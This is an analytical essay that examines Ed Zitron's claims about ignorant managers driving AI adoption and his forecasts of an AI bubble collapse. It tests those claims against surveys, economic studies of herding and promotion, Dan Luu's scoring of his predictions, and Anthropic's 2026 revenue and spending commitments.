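This comparison leaves out people who tried AI and gave up, who are more common among frontline employees. BCG counts 93% of leaders as regular users but only 74% of frontline employees. If only regular users save a workday, the shares become roughly 56% of all leaders and 31% of all frontline employees, a gap of 25 points instead of 18. That gap is substantial but much smaller than the one in Section's survey. The American employees whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed gave AI more credit for past productivity gains than executives did,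 but they expected future gains of only 0.9% over three years, while American executives expected 2.3%.

Zitron's account also depends on managers being the ones who push AI on everybody else. Yet Section found that only 7% of non-managers said their managers expected them to use it daily, and only 29% said they were encouraged to use it, while 55% of all respondents used it at least weekly. The last figure includes managers, so the comparison is rough, but orders from above can hardly explain all of this use. BCG found that regular use among frontline employees rose from 51% in 2025 to 74% in 2026. Its figures do not separate willing users from reluctant ones, so some of that rise may come from the kind of pressure Masnick and Cox described.

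Many people who aren't executives choose to use AI, which Zitron has trouble explaining, but in early 2026 many of them were using it for small things they could do without. Section's respondents most often named replacing Google search as their most valuable use (14%), and 40% said they would be fine never using AI again.

### Herding

A manager may also buy AI despite serious doubts about it, because rival firms are buying it. Economists call this herding. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models managers who imitate other managers' investments and ignore substantial information of their own. This is bad for society, but it can be rational for managers who worry about their reputation in the job market, since being wrong alone hurts them more than being wrong with everyone else.

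The model has able managers and poor ones, and nobody, including the managers themselves, knows which are which. Able managers get useful evidence about whether an investment will pay, while poor ones get noise. Able managers' evidence tends to agree because it reflects the same truth. Suppose one manager has invested and a second has evidence that the investment is bad. If the second manager refuses, employers see two managers disagreeing, which able managers seldom do, and may start to doubt him. If he invests and both lose money, employers can blame bad luck that would have affected anyone. Ottaviani and Sørensen, in a later comment on the paper, showed that managers in this model will usually herd even if able managers' evidence is not correlated.

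An example with invented numbers illustrates the incentive. Suppose a manager thinks an AI project has a 30% chance of success, and all his rivals are buying. If he buys and it succeeds, his career is unaffected. If it fails along with everyone else's, he loses 1 point. If he refuses, he loses 10 points for missing out if AI succeeds, and gains 2 for good judgment if it fails. On average, he loses 0.7 points by buying (0.7 × 1) and 1.6 by refusing (0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2). So he buys, although he thinks the project will probably fail. With these payoffs, he would buy whenever he put the chance of success above about 23%.

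IBM's most damaging answers fit this manager as well as they fit a Business Idiot. He too would invest for fear of falling behind, see most projects miss their targets, and end up with a pile of disconnected technology. He may be hurrying for ordinary competitive reasons rather than to protect his reputation, because a slow company could lose customers if a rival's AI works. A chief executive could give the same answer to IBM's question whether he feared for the company or for his job.

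Other evidence separates the explanations a little better. The people Suresh met who only pretended to believe in AI were herding, or something close to it, while the person who wrote the AI strategy was ignorant in just the way Zitron describes. Thousands of executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had done nothing for productivity, yet three quarters of all the executives asked expected their firms to be using it over the next three years. Many must therefore have known that AI had achieved little and meant to carry on. They could have been herding or being patient, but they were not ignorant of the results.

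The idea that managers copy each other to protect their careers, like Zitron's claim about promotion, does not explain founders such as Zuckerberg, who are hard to fire. Where it does explain a decision, Belshaw's objection to Zitron's remedy applies again, because a manager in that position already has doubts and lacks only a safe way to act on them.

### How companies choose their managers

Economists have studied Zitron's claim that companies promote people who look like managers more directly than the rest of his theory, though not in connection with AI. In *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, Benson, Li and Shue (2019) tested a different idea, the old joke that people rise until they reach a job they cannot do. Using records of sales workers at 131 American firms, they found that firms tended to promote the best sellers, who often made worse managers, even when other information better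 predicted who would manage well.

The study found that salespeople promoted into their first management posts had been measurably good at selling, but many were poor managers. This contradicts Zitron's account of how bad managers get promoted, though the result is something like the one he describes. Because the study covers only first promotions, it cannot rule out that appearances count for more near the top, where performance is harder to measure. The three economists also point out that a firm may accept some bad managers in order to give every salesperson a reason to work hard.

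Zitron's hostility to business degrees has better support. *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing* (Acemoglu, He and le Maire, 2022) studied what happened when firms in the United States and Denmark appointed managers with business degrees. Within five years, wages fell by 6% in the American firms and 3% in the Danish ones, relative to similar firms. Output, investment and employment grew no faster. When export demand rose, only managers without business degrees shared the extra profit with their workers. This is strong evidence for Zitron's claim about shareholder supremacy, that business schools teach managers to put owners ahead of workers. It is much weaker evidence that these managers don't understand the business, since their firms did not grow more slowly either.

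Zitron's remark that "Management isn't work" is a sarcastic summary of how he thinks managers see their jobs, but it raises the question of how much good management matters. Nicholas Bloom, who also worked on the survey of 6,000 executives, tested this with colleagues in an experiment at large textile firms in India. They gave randomly chosen plants free advice from consultants on tasks such as recording defects, maintaining machines and tracking stock. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom and colleagues, 2013) reports that productivity at these plants rose by 17% in the first year compared with plants that did not get the full help.

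So managing well is real work, and doing it badly is expensive. The economists concluded that the firms had not adopted these profitable practices earlier mainly because they lacked information. Some owners had never heard of the practices, and others did not believe they would pay. Most were family firms, whose owners had not reached the top by impressing a superior, yet they still did not know how to run their factories well.

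## Zitron's forecasts of an AI collapse and their record

Managers who do not understand what they are buying can waste money for years without causing a crash, so Zitron's forecast of a crash needs more premises. He had most of them a year before he coined the term Business Idiot. *The Rot-Com Bubble* (2024) argued that technology had begun to feel stale around 2019, and that by 2021 companies were trying to sell things that hardly existed, such as digital collectibles and the metaverse. Generative AI came next. In a talk that November, which Luu quotes, Zitron said that "none of these companies anymore really know how to grow" and that they were forcing AI into everything out of desperation.

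Zitron uses the Business Idiot to explain how AI products that users dislike can keep selling long enough for a large bubble to form. In his account, managers keep buying them and a deferential press encourages it. In *Premium: Bursting Bubbles* (2026), he accuses the media of believing anything with a large number or a big company attached, and some journalists of wanting to be friends with executives. He thinks OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, could not have raised the money for their models without flattering early coverage. In his account, the boom therefore lasts only as long as investors and lenders keep funding it.

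### The thesis at its strongest

In *The AI Hater's Manifesto* (2026), published in August, Zitron calls language models "an interesting technology" that can be useful for "speeding up small units of work", but he finds their cost inexcusable. This is a better argument than the one he made in 2025, because a tool can be useful and still earn far less than its makers spent on it. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (2026) points out that the internet became even bigger than investors in the 1990s had imagined. Pets.com had gone out of business by then. Zitron also has a stake in the matter. He reports nearly 115,000 subscribers and says his paid newsletter and podcast are now his business, so he makes his living largely by writing about the bubble.

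Zitron's latest account of the money in AI is *The Rot-Bomb Bubble*, published on 1 December 2026. Citing a November report from the Federal Reserve, he writes that the largest technology companies have more than $3 trillion in commitments that are not on their balance sheets. About $1 trillion is leases that have not started. The rest is guarantees on other companies' leases and "take-or-pay" contracts, which oblige a buyer to pay whether or not it uses what it ordered. Zitron adds $895 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend and $718 billion that Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle expect from OpenAI, for a total of a little over $4.6 trillion.

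This total probably counts some of the same computing twice. If Anthropic promises to rent a data center from a cloud company, which has promised to lease it from a developer, the total includes both promises even though there is only one data center. But Zitron is right to worry about the chain of promises. By his account, Microsoft's AI revenue in its last financial year was about $34 billion, of which $24.1 billion came from OpenAI, while its capital spending was about $115 billion. If OpenAI could not pay, Microsoft would lose about 70% of that revenue and still owe money on its leases.

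In *AI Is Slowing Down* (June 2026), Zitron estimated that the industry needs at least $3 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030, or about $670 billion a year if he means a cumulative total from the time of writing. He also estimated that building the 190 gigawatts of planned data centers would cost $9.5 trillion to $15 trillion, using a figure of $80 billion to $100 billion per gigawatt from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Those inputs actually give $15.2 trillion to $19 trillion, so he understated his own case. But companies may not build everything they have planned. The Argument observes that Zitron counts both the excessive plans and the delays and cancellations against the industry, although every cancelled data center reduces the glut he fears.

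Some people who reject most of what Zitron says about AI share his financial worry. Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* (2026) called a crash "highly likely" and noted that OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $830 billion, about 40 times its annual revenue. In *AI Had Better Work Out* (2026), Zitron quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, as saying that "we're going to have a problem" if AI does not work out. Two figures indicate how much a crash would hurt, though not whether one is coming. Nine companies tied to AI make up about 46.5% of the Nasdaq 100 share index, and shares make up 37.9% of American household wealth.

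### The claims of May 2025

The Business Idiot essay made several financial claims that readers can now check. Zitron wrote that generative AI companies together had annual recurring revenue of less than $10 billion, or $4 billion without OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies typically calculate this figure by multiplying a recent month's revenue by twelve. He took the number from The Information's database, so it was fair to use, but it quickly went out of date. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) collected Anthropic's own announcements, which put its annual rate at about $9 billion at the end of 2025, over $30 billion in April 2026 and over $47 billion in May.

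Zitron also wrote that loan payments due in October would "crush the life out of" CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. CoreWeave survived, and a year after those payments fell due, Zitron listed it among the nine companies that dominate the Nasdaq 100. He has also reported that Anthropic promised CoreWeave $30 billion, which makes CoreWeave another company that depends on payments from Anthropic.

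Zitron called Meta "a collapsing social network". According to Luu, Meta's revenue rose by 22% in 2025, to $201 billion, and its operating profit by 20%, to $83 billion. In the first half of 2026 revenue rose by 30% but profit by only 10%, so the operating margin fell from about 42% to 36%. A company whose revenue is growing by 30% is not collapsing, though shareholders may reasonably dislike the lower margin. Zitron could reply that he meant the quality of Facebook, in line with his idea of the Rot Economy. But Meta had still not run out of ways to grow, so he would need another reason for its turn to AI.

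### Luu's review

Dan Luu, a programmer who had earlier scored the predictions of well-known futurists, asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without asking for good or bad ones. He then read or skimmed the posts it linked to and dropped predictions that he thought ChatGPT had misread, that were unfalsifiable, or that were almost certain to come true.

Zitron did badly on the remaining forecasts. *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) reprints some of the results. When someone asked Zitron when the bubble would pop, he answered "No later than Q2 2026". That quarter ended in June, and in November he wrote that the bubble was "yet to burst". He expected the AI coding company Cursor to sell at a fire-sale price and thought even $10 billion implausible, but it sold in 2026 for $60 billion. Google forecast that its Gemini chatbot would have 500 million users by the end of the year.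 Zitron said the number was so unrealistic that Google should have fired its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, but Gemini reached 750 million.

The missed date is the most serious of these errors because it concerns Zitron's thesis itself. With Cursor, he misjudged what a buyer would pay, but extravagant prices are common in a bubble. With Gemini, he underestimated either the demand or Google's ability to get a product to people. Luu cites Dennis Snell's objection that the Gemini forecast contradicts Zitron's own theory. If Google is desperate enough to put AI everywhere, it can reach almost any number of users, so 500 million should not have seemed absurd.

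Luu uses Meta, Google and Microsoft to test the claim that large technology companies no longer know how to grow. In 2025, revenue grew 15% at Google's parent company and 17% at Microsoft. Some of Microsoft's growth comes from OpenAI's spending, which depends on investors. Microsoft's growth is therefore weaker evidence against a bubble than Meta's, which comes almost entirely from advertising.

The review is not a fair measure of everything Zitron has predicted. ChatGPT chose the list, so nobody knows what it missed or whether the predictions it found are typical. Luu's filter also removed some successes, such as the prediction that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, after which OpenAI raised the money. Luu had a good reason to exclude it, since a company that spends more than it earns must do one or the other, but such exclusions leave a list of Zitron's bolder claims.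 Luu also says that his post almost certainly contains errors, and he has already corrected one prediction that he had matched to the wrong OpenAI model.

Luu is especially critical of Zitron's confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, squares the gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. Someone who gives 60% to an event that never happens scores 0.36, while someone who gives it 99% scores 0.98. Luu reads some of Zitron's predictions as more than 99.9999% certain, so each miss would score almost 1, the worst possible score. But Zitron did not give percentages, and he is probably exaggerating for effect, since he writes as a polemicist who wants Pichai fired.

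Zitron has answered such complaints in general terms. Luu quotes him as standing by his prediction but saying that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time" and that he would rather describe what the bubble's popping would involve. Without a date, however, a prediction can never be shown to be wrong. In *Bursting Bubbles*, he scorns the saying that being early is the same as being wrong. A crash in 2027 would support his view of the finances, but the date he gave would still be wrong.

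### Zitron's arithmetic and his accusations

Zitron once calculated that Anthropic's revenue for 2025 was $3.6 billion, and suggested that something was wrong with the company's figures. In a passage that Luu quotes, the journalist Timothy B. Lee reports that Zitron's spreadsheet left out the first ten days of February, counted the first ten days of March twice, treated the two months from 21 August to 21 October as one, and skipped the rest of October. The February and March errors roughly cancel out, but the others remove about forty days from late in the year, when a fast-growing company earns most. Luu says that fixing these errors resolves the discrepancy.

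In May 2026 Zitron questioned Anthropic's figures again, arguing in *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle* (2026) that revenue of $4.8 billion for the first quarter was hard to reconcile with the annual rates the company had announced, which were $14 billion in mid-February and $19 billion in early March. The figures need not conflict, though he had some reason to question them. A straight line through all the announced rates, from December to April, gives only about $4.1 billion for the quarter. But an annual rate usually describes the month just past, and Anthropic's sales were rising fast. Shifting the line by half a month to allow for this gives about $4.9 billion.

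The Argument sees these suspicions as a retreat. In 2024 Zitron quoted companies that said they were hardly using AI, which was a sound business argument at the time. By 2026 he was increasingly alleging fraud. He said he would bet that OpenAI was counting free usage as revenue, though he admitted he had no proof. Once he has dismissed the revenue as false, he can also dismiss any plan based on it, and no published figure can change his mind.

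Zitron is not the only person to doubt Anthropic's revenue figures. Fortune's *OpenAI revenue chief accuses rival Anthropic of goosing revenue projections* (2026) describes an internal memo in which Denise Dresser of OpenAI reportedly wrote that Anthropic overstated its annual revenue rate by about $8 billion because of how it counted revenue shared with cloud companies. Dresser works for a competitor, and even if she was right, subtracting $8 billion from the $30 billion Anthropic announced that month leaves $22 billion, more than double the rate at the end of 2025.

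Nick Heer, who writes the blog Pixel Envy, objects to Zitron's prominence as well as his mistakes. In extracts that Tsai reprints, Heer calls each of Zitron's articles "an impenetrable wall of text" whose volume feels substantial, and says they are far more incendiary and conspiratorial than many people remember. Heer accepts that financial experts and more reputable journalists have raised plenty of concerns about AI spending, and would like the media to interview them instead of Zitron.

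### What the models can do

Zitron's premise that AI does too little has held up less well than his financial argument. In the summer of 2024, according to The Argument, he wrote that generative AI "cannot do much more than it is currently doing", and in January 2026 he said that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago". The Argument reports that a model as good as GPT-4 now costs about a thousandth of what GPT-4 did at release, and that about 30% of Fortune 500 companies have contracts with a leading AI start-up.

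In programming, for example, Luu says AI can now write a new engine for finding patterns in text, with its own compiler, and then adapt the search program ripgrep to run faster on his machine, all with only minutes of human time. He thinks experts would probably have charged at least a million dollars for this. He also had ChatGPT and Claude check his post about Zitron for mistakes. He had found such checks nearly useless a year earlier, but this time both found real errors, although ChatGPT also flagged some of his jokes.

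In one of the tests Zitron describes in the *Manifesto*, a chatbot took thirty minutes to "sort of" find the fault in an add-on for his son's copy of Minecraft. These are all anecdotes, but Luu's is much closer to the work that companies pay for. Zitron also concedes in *Bursting Bubbles* that language models are now a dangerous tool for the average cybercriminal, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they only do an impression of work.

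Sales are better evidence than anecdotes. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from the tokens its customers use, and a smaller part from subscriptions. Unlike Cal State, which paid for many unused accounts, a company that pays by the token pays only for what it uses. Some of that use is waste, as Uber's leaderboard showed, but waste alone is unlikely to explain a twelvefold rise in revenue in a year.

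### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic published its third-quarter results on 2 November 2026, before a planned public share sale. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, reported revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Revenue grew about 47% from the previous quarter, compared with about 144% growth in the second quarter. The company had an operating loss of $567 million after a second-quarter operating profit, and attributed the loss mainly to expensive short-term computing contracts. It also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments.

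Anthropic's revenue counts heavily against Zitron. The company took in more in three months than the whole industry was earning at an annual rate when he wrote the Business Idiot essay. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months, which implies more than $11 billion for the second quarter, above the $10.9 billion projection that Zitron disputed in May. He now relies on Anthropic's filing himself for his $895 billion figure. The operating loss was also small, at about three cents per dollar of revenue. The net loss for the nine months was far larger, at $104 billion, but $94 billion of it was an accounting charge related to financing agreements.

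The commitments do not resolve Zitron's financial worry. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic must spend $70 billion of the $895 billion within twelve months. At its third-quarter pace, it would take in $68 billion over that period, so without further growth this spending alone would exceed its revenue. Zitron notes that more than $435 billion of the total, over six years of revenue at the same pace, cannot be cancelled.

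Anthropic therefore has to keep growing, and its customers are free to leave. In *Anthropic's turbo-growth is only half the AI story*, Kwok warned in May that it would be dangerous to assume the demand will last. A Hacker News commenter quoted by Tsai expects programmers, who are among the heaviest users, to move much of their work to cheaper models that anyone can download. Competition also gives a model less time to earn back its cost. The Argument cites an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which found that OpenAI made money from running GPT-5 but replaced it before recovering its development costs.

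Programming alone probably cannot pay for the data centers. The Argument estimates that American companies spend around $250 billion a year on the salaries of software engineers and testers. Even if AI companies captured all of it, that would be well under half of the $670 billion a year that Zitron's estimate implies. They would have to find the rest in other occupations and countries, which they may manage to do. But the people who signed Anthropic's contracts build the technology and know it well, so if they have ordered too much computing, the cause will be a bad forecast of demand rather than the ignorance that Zitron sees in the Business Idiot.
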